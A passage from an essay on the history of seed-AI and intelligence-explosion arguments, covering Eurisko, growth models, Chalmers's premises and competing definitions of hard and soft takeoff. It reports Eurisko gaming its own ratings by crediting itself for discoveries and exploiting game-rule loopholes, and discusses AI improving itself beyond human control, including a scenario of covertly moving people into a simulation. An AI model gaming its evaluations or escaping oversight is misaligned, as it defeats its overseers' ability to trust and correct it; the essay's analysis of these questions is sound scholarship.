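AM needed new heuristics for the new fields it had opened up but had no way to find them. To solve this, Lenat made heuristics another subject for Eurisko to explore. For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, one for when to apply it and one for what to do, and changes to blocks of that size nearly always produced useless rules. Lenat gradually divided the blocks among dozens of "slots", each for a single kind of content. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, Eurisko began to produce good heuristics.

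Eurisko stored heuristics in the same way as other concepts, so one heuristic could change another. Lenat gives an example:

1. Eurisko had used a heuristic called H12 many times.
2. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything that had often succeeded.
3. Eurisko made a version of H12 with an "or" in place of an "and" in its conditions.
4. The new version passed a quick test of relevance much more often, but it never turned out to be truly relevant any more often.
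5. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.
6. After trying the new rules for a while, it permanently kept that one and a variant of another.

In a very small way, the program had become better at improving itself.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to represent the game. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Most human players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody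 connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet made up mostly of fast, unarmoured ships.

Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules, and he doubted that much of what it found would apply to real navies. For instance, under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. Lenat also did much of the work himself. About every 12 hours of running time, he deleted heuristics that he thought were wrong and rewarded ones that he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victories and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

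Eurisko's results in other fields were mixed. In chip design, it found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons reported in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that three experiments had produced some novel designs and design rules. In mathematics, Eurisko produced about 200 interesting new concepts in about 500 hours of running, but no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

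Lenat was still working on Eurisko when he wrote his 1983 account, and he was optimistic about it, but he did identify what held it back. Eurisko did well when its way of representing ideas suited the subject. A new subject called for new kinds of slot, which the program could invent but rarely did. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown also stressed how much depends on representation, and admitted that learning new heuristics had proved much harder than it had first seemed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines very close, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

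In 1984 Lenat began to build Cyc, a large store of common-sense knowledge. Lenat (1995) described this knowledge as a "critical mass" that would allow programs to gather more by reading and machine learning from the mid-1990s. He had built the nearest thing to a seed AI, and he seems to have come to think that such a program must know a great deal before it can usefully teach itself.

Yudkowsky drew a more hopeful lesson from Eurisko. He conceded in 2002 that its results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but he thought researchers had treated it as a failed hypothesis when they could have reused its methods. He guessed that they hadn't done so because the code wasn't public and the design was too complex to rebuild in an afternoon. Outsiders had to rely largely on Lenat's own description until the code turned up. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame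 describes finding it in an archive of old Stanford files after a chat in November 2023.

### More hardware, less able programs

Computing power was another reason to think that a fairly weak program might be enough. *Creating Friendly AI* lists the ability to add hardware among the reasons why AIs might improve "enormously past the human level", and its chapter on policy compares progress in AI safety with progress in computing power. The hardware argument runs as follows:

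1. Computers get faster every year, whether or not anyone makes progress in AI.
2. Speed can make up for poor design, because a program that guesses badly may still succeed if it can make enough guesses.
3. So the later a seed AI arrives, the less able it has to be to cross the takeoff threshold.
4. It will also find more computing power waiting for it once it has crossed.

The program Eurisko spent 1,300 hours of computer time on fleet design. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a computer in 2000 was about four thousand times as fast as one in 1982 and could have done the same work in about 20 minutes.

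But Lenat did part of the work himself. He must have checked the program about a hundred times during those 1,300 hours, and a faster chip wouldn't have made him any faster. Speed also helps less when a program has to search a very large number of possibilities. A Traveller ship had about 50 features with roughly ten settings each, which makes about 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs. A computer a thousand times as fast can try every combination of only three more features in the same time.

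How often the program's guesses succeed matters most. In chip design, about one in 500 of Eurisko's plausible candidates was interesting. Lenat thought a task with odds of one in a billion would have been out of reach in the 1980s. A program running four thousand times faster could handle odds of one in two million, which is still far from one in a billion. More hardware lets a program with fairly good heuristics succeed at longer odds, but it does little for a program with poor heuristics.

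Yampolskiy adds that buying hardware isn't recursive self-improvement, since more memory doesn't make a system any better at improving itself. To count as recursive self-improvement, the system would have to design a better kind of memory.

### Objections to the premises

Design is an intellectual skill, but designers also have to test their designs. Lenat held that a discovery program needs some way to carry out experiments or simulate them, and he warned that a simulator limits what the program can discover. A program given a simulator based on Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but not Einstein's. Software is easier to test than physics because a program can run a piece of code and time it, but general intelligence is much harder to test. Yampolskiy notes that a change may improve a system in one area and make it worse in another, so it can be hard to tell whether the new version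 is better.

A program can read its own code without understanding it, as Lenat's Eurisko showed. Lenat let Eurisko rewrite the control procedure that determined what it did next, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs". Small edits worked slightly better. Eurisko found that one of Lisp's two tests for equality was a special case of the other, and it tried swapping them in its own code. Most swaps were useless or introduced errors, but a few were improvements. Lenat compared large programs to an unstable equilibrium, in which almost any random change does damage.

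Self-editing also makes a system's own ratings less reliable. One of Eurisko's heuristics reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers for every valuable new conjecture. Lenat eventually had to put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

One problem for the claim that useful changes take less than human-level ability is that human researchers hadn't managed to build a self-improving AI. Yampolskiy reports an argument that self-improvement would need "hyperhuman" ability to get started, which would be a catch-22 because self-improvement was supposed to produce that ability. Eurisko is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because it had no general intelligence and still found some improvements to itself. But those improvements never led to a process that could continue without Lenat. As late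 as 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

Even a program that keeps finding improvements may find smaller and smaller ones, so the argument also depends on whether gains compound.

The premise that nothing halts the process at human level is the easiest to defend, and Yudkowsky's case against a lasting human-equivalent stage supports it. The physical limits on computation that Yampolskiy lists are very far from anything people have built. His better point is that some problems are so hard that greater intelligence doesn't help much. An AI could pass human level and still not do much better than people on those problems.

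### Hibbard's grounding objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that a program could even reach the end of stage I without a long education. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) wrote that real machine intelligence was decades away because no research at the time was making real progress on the "grounding problem". He thought symbols had to be grounded in sensory experience, and reasoning and planning in learning. He argued that nobody can reason intelligently about horses unless the word "horse" is connected to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He expected a solution to require much faster computers than AI researchers were using.

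If this is right, an AI can't become intelligent just by rewriting its code. Until it has a lot of experience of the world, its symbols mean nothing, and better code for handling them won't help. This objection seems to apply especially to the handwritten symbols of stage I.

Yudkowsky agreed with Hibbard that an AI needs experience, and they disagreed mainly about how much and what kind. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote of intelligence without senses that "we tried it and it didn't work". His own design included sensory systems and placed the AI in a simulated world where it could form symbols for itself. He could reasonably reply to Hibbard that an AI improving software can run code and observe what happens, which grounds its symbols for code even if it has no experience of physical things such as horses. But an AI that knew only about code would find it hard to judge whether a change had made it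 more intelligent about anything else.

### How AI systems rose after 2020

The general AI systems of the 2020s improved in a different way. Companies such as OpenAI trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing, and later on images and other data. Training adjusted the networks' internal settings, but people designed the training procedure, and the networks didn't plan the adjustments. People also designed each new generation of models, and much of the progress came from more data and computing power.

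These systems first acquired broad skills, some of them at or above human level, and only later became useful for AI research. That order is closer to the reverse of Yudkowsky's scheme, in which the AI learns to understand and redesign itself in stage II and reaches human levels of skill in stage III. People also "taught" the systems almost from the beginning, by training them on human data.

Yudkowsky had rejected something like this in 1999, when he wrote that AI was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He didn't think adding a lot of knowledge would be enough either. A large neural network trained on human writing is much closer to what he rejected than to the collection of specially designed parts he had in mind. The hardware argument proved more accurate, because faster computers did allow people to succeed with a less elaborate design than he thought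 necessary. But people used most of the extra computing power to train models, not to run a program that rewrote itself.

Hibbard was right that reasoning would have to come from learning, and that this would take much faster computers. But a system doesn't seem to need senses of its own to reason usefully, since many language models learned from text alone and can answer most ordinary questions about horses. One could reply that the people who wrote the text had seen horses. In that case symbols do need grounding, but other people's experience can provide it.

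The record gives some support to the premise that useful work on AI requires less than human-level general ability. OpenAI's research agents of 2026 were useful even though they were still much weaker than people at parts of the job. But people directed the research and often had to step in. This is closer to an early phase of the 1999 plan, in which AI would be "a quiet, behind-the-scenes programming tool", than to a seed AI. Yampolskiy calls improvement by a team of people and programs "indirect", and reserves "direct" for a system that is responsible for all of its own modifications. People can still slow indirect improvement as long as the programs need them.

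## Does self-improvement feed on itself?

Eurisko improved some of its own rules, but each improvement did little to lead to the next, and Lenat had to keep stepping in. For a seed AI to become superhuman by its own efforts, each improvement would have to make further ones easier to find, by enough to make up for the easy ones it has already used. Progress would then speed up. Otherwise, the AI may keep improving but take longer over each step.

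### The series of 1996

In November 1996, Yudkowsky quantified this idea in a message to the Extropians list, claiming that computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". The next day, in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which gives the argument at more length. In this argument, people double the speed of computers every two years. Once AIs do the work, each doubling also speeds them up, so successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, which adds up to four years. After ten doublings, computers are about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and only 34 hours of the four years remain for all the later doublings.

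The philosopher David Chalmers traced this reasoning to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers also noted that Yudkowsky had since marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends.

The series makes four assumptions:

- AIs do all of the research, and do it as well as the people they replace.
- An AI on a computer twice as fast gets through twice as much research in the same time.
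- Each doubling takes as much work as the one before, however advanced computers become.
- Nothing else holds up the work, such as experiments or the building of factories.

Members of the list attacked several of these at once. Hanson replied that computer power isn't the same as intelligence, and asked for a better argument that power would double every two subjective years. Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, denied even the starting point. He thought hardware was already close to saturation, because processors were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory. He was too early, since computers kept getting much faster for many years.

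Hanson (1998) returned to the series that September in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. But he thought it conflicted with the history of computing, because far more people worked on hardware than fifty years earlier, yet doubling times had not shortened in proportion. He had no figures and asked if anyone else did. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the next year would double the pace.

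If Hanson was right about the history, there are two possible explanations. The extra researchers may have contributed almost nothing, in which case faster AI researchers might not contribute much either. Or they may have helped, but only enough to offset the work getting harder. The second explanation is compatible with runaway growth. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of researchers doubles every ten years while computer speed doubles every two. In ten years computers become 32 times as fast, and twice as many researchers are just enough to keep the pace steady. If AIs did the research on the computers they were improving, the same 32-fold gain in speed would multiply research effort by 32, when only a doubling was needed to keep the pace steady. Doubling times would shrink, though less quickly than in Yudkowsky's series.

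Damien Sullivan objected that computers were already part of such a loop. Engineers used one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted they could design current chips without the previous ones. So far, the loop had produced steady exponential growth. He expected computers to take over more of the work, but he didn't see why growth would then become explosive.

Yudkowsky later examined this loop in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by asking how much progress at the chip maker Intel would slow if its engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018. He said he didn't know, but he thought it would be "way off base" to expect engineers with the old machines to fall back to the 1998 rate of progress. Engineers do much of the thinking themselves, so faster computers speed up only part of their work. Yudkowsky's series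 requires AIs to do all of it. As long as people remain essential, it is more natural to expect Sullivan's exponential growth.

### Was the series a lower bound?

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to be a plausible scenario. He said nothing justified endless doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. He still thought the series was useful as a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in the quality of thought, so he argued that real progress would be even more disruptive.

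Hanson didn't accept that the series was a lower bound, because it might also be far too optimistic in other ways. He seems right. Although a lower bound on the speed of progress can leave out things that would speed it up, it has to include whatever would slow it down, and the series ignores rising difficulty and every delay other than the researchers' thinking time.

Hanson wanted a technical analysis of timing, but Yudkowsky refused to supply equations, saying that such equations had never successfully predicted the course of the human race. He said he could "fake up" a graph from Eurisko's runs and past trends in computing, but it would be a "statistical lie". He did think he could build a superhuman AI within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. His estimate of the time from then to the Singularity was very rough,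 between one hour and one year.

Greg Burch, another subscriber, suggested that the analysis Hanson wanted was impossible until someone could quantify intelligence. Hanson disagreed, saying there were many reasonable ways to make the concept more precise.

### A simple growth model

A formula makes it easier to see what they disagreed about. The one below is an illustration, and none of the writers on the list proposed it. Suppose a single number *I* stands for an AI's capability and starts at 1. Let it grow at the rate

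dI/dt = c·I<sup>k</sup>

Here *c* sets the initial pace, and *k* sets how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains. If *k* is 0, a more capable AI improves no faster than a weaker one. If *k* is between 0 and 1, it improves faster, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *k* is 1, doublings come at regular intervals, like compound interest. If *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With *c* = 0.5 a year, capability grows like this:

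| k | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | No finite value |

The 1996 series corresponds roughly to *k* = 2. Computer speed counts once because each step is a doubling, so faster computers gain more in absolute terms. It counts again because the researchers themselves run at that speed.

Growth without limit is impossible in a finite world, so *k* would have to fall at some point. The important question is how capable the AI becomes before then. A value of *k* above 1 also doesn't guarantee a sudden change. With *k* = 1.1 and the same *c*, growth accelerates from the start, but the formula doesn't reach infinity for twenty years. The philosophical critique *Against the singularity hypothesis* accordingly treats accelerating growth and a break in human history as separate parts of the claim.

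The dispute is over *k*, which nobody could measure in 2002 because there was no self-improving AI to observe apart from Eurisko. Even a working example might not have settled the dispute quickly, because after one year the cases of *k* = 0.5 and *k* = 1 differ by only about 6%, probably less than the error in any measure of general capability.

The value of *k* also depends on how one measures capability, so a claim about *k* means little without a specified scale. For example, if *I* grows at a steady compound rate, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year.

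### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers gave the argument for an intelligence explosion its most careful form. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
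3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step holds only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Both periods are much longer than Yudkowsky had in mind.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But Chalmers also considered gains that halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The AI's intelligence would then never rise more than about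 21% above its starting level.

He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he still found the proportionality thesis plausible, mainly because small differences in design ability can produce very different results. He pointed out that Turing designed a computer and an average person would not have. This is good evidence that ability matters a great deal at a given moment, but weaker evidence about whether the next advance will be easier or harder, which the thesis depends on.

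Chalmers pointed out that a system much less intelligent than a human could start the process, if it could design something significantly better than itself and its successors could do the same. This is the seed AI argument in general form. But he added that humans are the clearest example of a system with this ability, and that it isn't obvious that any less intelligent system has it.

The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers used two abilities instead. One, perhaps programming, is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with still more. The other is an ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and it has to rise along with the first. The explosion could therefore be narrower than Good imagined. An AI might become extraordinarily good at programming without becoming much better at medicine or politics.

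The premises leave the speed almost entirely open. Chalmers expected quick progress beyond AI+ because he thought such systems would run on hardware much faster than brains, so each generation would take less time.

### A speed explosion or an intelligence explosion

Chalmers noted that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) took this further in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, which defined a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computing resources and an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond human level.

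He imagined a society of software minds in a simulated world. If someone speeds up the minds and their world by the same factor, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the society's speed explode until they can no longer follow it, but the inhabitants are no more intelligent than before.

If the minds speed up but their surroundings do not, each mind has more time to think about each thing it observes and should make better decisions. But it has less new information for each hour of thought, so the benefit may have a limit. Extra computing power could instead be used to run more minds. A larger society may invent more per year, but Hutter saw no clear tendency for groups to make more intelligent decisions as they grow.

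The 1996 series is an argument for a speed explosion. It implies an intelligence explosion only if we also assume that faster researchers would discover better designs for minds. They probably would discover some, but the series gives no reason to think those discoveries would come at the same accelerating rate.

Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, a player could quickly learn a perfect strategy, and more speed would not improve its play after that. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no feasible computer could find it by searching every line of play to the end, so players can only get closer to it. By Hutter's mathematical definition, general intelligence has a maximum that no real computer can reach. He thought humans were probably far below this maximum, but couldn't rule out that they were already near it.

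A limit would defeat the argument only if humans were already close to it, since a distant one would still let an AI far surpass people. Neither Hutter nor Chalmers saw good reason to think humans were that close.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky wanted the formal analysis he had refused to give Hanson fifteen years earlier. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) identified the central question as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI invests mental work in better algorithms, faster processors or more hardware, which produce more mental work that it can invest again. He wanted each side to write down its assumed returns as a curve and state which historical observations would prove it wrong.

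He illustrated the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that split an atom led, on average, to 1.0006 new neutrons. Because the factor was just above one, the reaction sustained itself, and it doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out after a delay, which kept the doubling time that long. With the same factor and no delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. Whether growth sustains itself and how fast it goes are therefore separate questions. (A constant factor slightly above one gives compound growth, which is the case of *k* = 1 in the formula.)

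Yudkowsky then described three possible outcomes for AI.

In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes much more work than the last, so returns grow only as the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.91. If it then invests those along with the original 1,000, it gets back about 6.915, and further rounds barely increase the return. AI might still reach human level, but it wouldn't go much further.

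In an "intelligence combustion", AIs contribute to an economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed that it was a fair description. Hanson had predicted that the world economy would double every one to twelve months. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, but people would have some chance to react.

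In an "intelligence explosion", one AI becomes much more intelligent through changes it can make quickly, such as rewriting its software or buying more computers. Yudkowsky argued for this outcome by pointing to human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so larger gains in intelligence had apparently not become much harder for evolution to produce. He added that human inventors had never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains, but an AI could do the equivalent.

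He called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", though it does count against the idea that intelligence becomes exponentially harder to improve just below the human level. But natural selection works very differently from a programmer, so the same steps may not be hard for both. The evidence also stops at humans, so it can't establish how hard improvement is beyond that level. The point about reinvestment is stronger because it identifies a real difference, which is that AIs would have more ways than people to benefit from their discoveries. It doesn't establish how large those benefits would be.

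### Walsh's objections

In 2016, the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave several reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion was inevitable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises them along with replies from other writers.

Walsh argued, much as Vinge had, that speed alone won't make computers more intelligent than people, just as a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. Everitt and his co-authors cited replies that AIs could also have better ways of representing problems, and that a computer copy of a human brain would start with human abilities, not a dog's. Walsh's point holds against anyone who relies on speed alone, but it doesn't apply to an AI that already does useful research.

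He also asked why self-improvement should take off at human level. The seed AI argument doesn't require this, and Yudkowsky expected takeoff to begin somewhat earlier. Human level matters somewhat because people build the first AIs, so an AI that is better than people at designing AIs can do something its designers could not. But that threshold involves only one skill, and an AI could cross it before or after it matches people in other skills.

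Walsh's remaining objections are that intelligence may have limits, that returns may diminish and that some problems may be too hard for any computer. These bear most directly on whether *k* is high. By contrast, Everitt and his co-authors cited Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times as fast as a human, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. This speed would make up for much, but not all, of the rising difficulty. If every further step took ten times as much thought as the last, six more steps would cancel out a millionfold increase in speed.

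Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a chart of chess programs' ratings from the 1980s onwards. The ratings rose in an almost straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. This looks like a clear case of diminishing returns.

But the conclusion depends on the rating scale. A player with a 100-point advantage should score about 64% against the weaker player, or odds of roughly 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about the same factor. So if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Walsh had warned that growth can look fast on one scale and ordinary on another, and that warning applies equally to his side's argument. Chess programs also don't design computers or other chess programs. Their ratings show how much skill a given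 amount of computing produces, but not whether that skill helps create the next improvement.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Sceptics could point to a long record by 2025. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a manuscript dated 30 November, reviewed AI progress from 2023 to 2025 and found no case of sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, regarded warnings about superintelligence as a distraction from the power of large technology companies. His main evidence was:

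- People, not AI models, had proposed every major change in how AI models worked.
- Attempts at self-improvement made modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off.
- Performance continued to improve smoothly as companies used more computing power, with no sudden acceleration.
- Yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025. Over much of that period, yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

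El Louadi argued that if AI were driving its own progress, each gain should have taken fewer resources than the last. His strongest point is that people supplied the main ideas, because this bears directly on whether AI was improving itself.

The MMLU figures are much weaker evidence. Scores can't exceed 100%, so yearly gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. El Louadi also cited OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose gains levelled off after a few extra steps of reasoning. These models spend longer on a question before answering but don't redesign themselves, so their results are little evidence of what would happen if they did.

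In the preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reviewed systems that revise their own answers, instructions, stored skills, internal settings or surrounding software. They distinguished "weak" recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks by a fixed method, from the "strong" kind, in which the method itself improves. Only the strong kind meets the definition of recursive self-improvement used here, and they concluded that no system in actual use had convincingly achieved it.

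Most of the self-improvement loops reviewed soon levelled off. In Self-Refine, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answer, but the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct errors in their reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models can also make their output less varied, a problem known as model collapse.

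The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to a seed AI, because it can rewrite the software that directs its language model. But it still relies on human-designed tests to tell whether a new version is better. Eurisko also had trouble judging improvements, because its heuristics could earn high ratings without deserving them. Zhang and colleagues also proved, within their formal model, that no general procedure can correctly decide for every possible change whether it is an improvement. A system can still test particular changes, as programmers do. Gains are therefore more likely to compound in qualities that are easy to test reliably, such as a program's speed, than in general intelligence.

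They hypothesized that the loops stop because a system needs an adequate description of its own workings to keep improving them, and current language models have only partial access to theirs. They compared this to von Neumann's critical level of complexity. If they are right, present systems level off because they are below the threshold, and we can't infer from this how fast a system above it would improve.

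Few companies now leave an AI to improve itself alone, so the more important feedback loop in practice involves people and AIs together. In such a loop, AI can speed up research without making it keep accelerating. If AI did half of all research instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast, but it would stay at that pace until AI took over more of people's share.

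## What hard takeoff and soft takeoff meant

Even if an AI's improvements build on each other, going from infrahuman to superhuman could take an afternoon or half a century. By 1998, writers on the Extropians list were calling this transition a "takeoff" and describing it as hard or soft. Some writers of the period used "hard" to mean fast and "soft" to mean slow, while others used "hard" to mean that the AI no longer needed people. The best-known early text to use both terms doesn't define either.

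### Vinge's three outcomes

Vinge wrote that text as a message during the two-week open discussion that Hanson arranged in September 1998, and Hanson forwarded it to the list on 16 September. In it, Vinge divided the future, "for planning purposes", into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no Singularity, or at least none that anyone could recognise.

Vinge gave no durations, so the best guide to his meaning is how he described particular routes. He saw a "high possibility of a hard takeoff" with AI. Amplifying human intelligence might be slow to develop but explosive once it happened, and it could "sneak up on us" out of research that didn't seem relevant to the public. The gentlest route was "Metaman", in which people and their machines come to form something like a single global organism. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this had happened centuries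 ago. A takeoff that gentle would be hard to tell apart from a Singularity that nobody can recognise, which Vinge had grouped with no Singularity at all.

He then ranked the possibilities, although he called betting on them "really foolish now". From most to least likely, they were:

1. A very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution", which apparently meant large numbers of small connected computers.
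2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification and Metaman, tied.

The ranking mixes speeds with mechanisms, so it is hard to tell how likely he thought a soft takeoff was overall. But the hard takeoff he considered most likely was spread across many computers, whereas people later tended to associate the term with a single self-improving program.

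Vinge used both terms without explaining them, as if his readers already knew them, and he may not have been the first to use either. In what seems to be a slightly earlier message in the same discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence enhancement has "a relatively long takeoff time".

### A takeoff without human help

In August 2001, Yudkowsky defined "hard takeoff" as self-improvement that continues well past human intelligence without significant human help. He did not mention time in the definition. He added that the term did not mean whatever happens as soon as an AI starts to modify its own code, though a takeoff might turn out to begin at that point.

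Oddly, under this definition, an AI that improved itself unaided for thirty years would have a hard takeoff, while one that became superhuman in a week with constant help from its programmers would not. Yudkowsky probably wasn't thinking of either case. In 1998 he had guessed that the last stretch before the Singularity would take between an hour and a year, so he would have expected an AI to improve quickly once it no longer needed human help.

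Spike Jones, whose question that July had started the argument over what "Singularity" meant, thought about takeoff in terms of speed. In March 2000, he had tried to imagine a "slow Singularity" and asked if anyone had mapped out all the possible outcomes (Jones, 2000, *both denOtter and Yudkowsky*). He returned to the subject in December 2001, after Yudkowsky referred to people "in denial" about the hard takeoff model. Jones agreed that this was perhaps the best-known model but wanted to look at alternatives, if possible with equations (Jones, 2001, *how shall the singularity take off?*).

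He suggested that the equation for growth might contain terms that had been zero at historical rates. For example, a lesser AI might try to stop or reverse the growth of AI, as some people try to turn back the advance of knowledge. The result could be a soft takeoff, or a series of failed "Spikelets" before "The Spike", another name for the Singularity. In this example AIs both drive the growth and resist it, so a takeoff could be soft even if people had no part in it, which Yudkowsky's definition doesn't allow.

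By April 2002 Jones was treating hardness as a matter of degree. He mentioned that members had discussed soft and hard takeoffs at Extro 5, an Extropian conference, and described the "hardest takeoff" he knew of, which he believed Yudkowsky and others favoured. In this scenario, the AI writes all the necessary software without human guidance in the last few minutes before the Singularity, then becomes so advanced that it can move everyone into a simulation without their noticing. Jones asked "hard takeoff fans" if he had this about right. Yudkowsky objected that moving people into a simulation against their will would violate Friendliness, but he didn't comment on the timescale. This weakly suggests that he found a few minutes reasonable, though it isn't evidence that he had made speed part of the definition.

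### Minutes, days or years

In May 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was building a system called Novamente, described a hard takeoff as what happens when a roughly human-level AI works on its own code to become more intelligent (Goertzel, 2002). In theory its intelligence would then grow exponentially, though he warned that nobody could estimate the exponent and that the process might run into unforeseen limits. He reported that people who found the idea plausible disagreed about its speed, with some expecting minutes or hours and others expecting years, so a hard takeoff in this sense could take years.

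Goertzel also counted the takeoff as starting at roughly human level, whereas Yudkowsky guessed that it would start significantly earlier. This difference can change the length of a takeoff even if both writers expect the same events. Suppose an AI improves itself without help for five years before reaching human level, then far surpasses that level within a week. Its takeoff lasted about five years if we count from when it stopped needing help, but only a week if we count from human level.

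Bostrom didn't use the word "takeoff" in his 2003 paper, but he wrote that the passage from roughly human-level AI to "full-blown superintelligence, with revolutionary applications" might be very rapid, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". Including applications makes the claim bolder, since an AI might become far more intelligent in days and still need months to build anything.

Bostrom called the possibility that superintelligence would emerge suddenly "the singularity hypothesis", and cited Vinge and the discussion that Hanson edited. But Vinge had listed a soft takeoff as one way the Singularity could happen. If superintelligence emerged gradually over thirty years, Bostrom's singularity hypothesis would be false, but Vinge could still say that the Singularity had happened through a soft takeoff.

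### Four questions

A later definition shows how much the term came to include. LessWrong's *ai takeoff*, a community reference page, describes a hard takeoff as one that takes "minutes, days, or months", is abrupt and local, and happens without human control. This combines answers to four questions:

- How long does the takeoff last?
- Is there a jump, or does the AI's ability rise steadily?
- Does the AI still need people in order to improve?
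- Does one project pull ahead of the rest of the world?

Three invented cases show that the answers don't have to go together, although people often assume that a takeoff without human help is also short, sudden and confined to one project.

In one hypothetical case, an infrahuman AI redesigns itself with no help from people. It takes thirty years to become superhuman because it has to test each new version for a year. Several countries have similar machines, which improve at about the same pace.

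In one hypothetical case, university researchers publish a much better way to train AI, and a dozen companies adopt it at once. People do all the design work, and three months later each company has a superhuman model, although its previous model was far below human level.

In one scenario, a single company owns most of the world's AI chips. Its engineers and AIs together improve its models slightly every week, and the models go from infrahuman to superhuman in eighteen months. Its rivals fall steadily further behind.

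| | Thirty-year machine | Published method | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long? | Thirty years | Three months | Eighteen months |
| A jump? | No | Yes | No |
| People needed? | No | Yes | Yes |
| One project ahead? | No | No | Yes |

Under Yudkowsky's 2001 definition, only the thirty-year machine has a hard takeoff, although it is by far the slowest of the three cases. Jones used the terms to describe speed, and in that sense the same case is soft. The published method is closest to the sudden emergence Bostrom described, although people do all the work in that case.

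It can be hard to tell whether progress is sudden or gradual, because the answer may depend on how often models are tested. If the companies that adopted the published method tested their models every day during training, they might see a steep but smooth rise, and would see a jump only when they compared each finished model with the one before it.

### FOOM, and slow takeoffs that are fast

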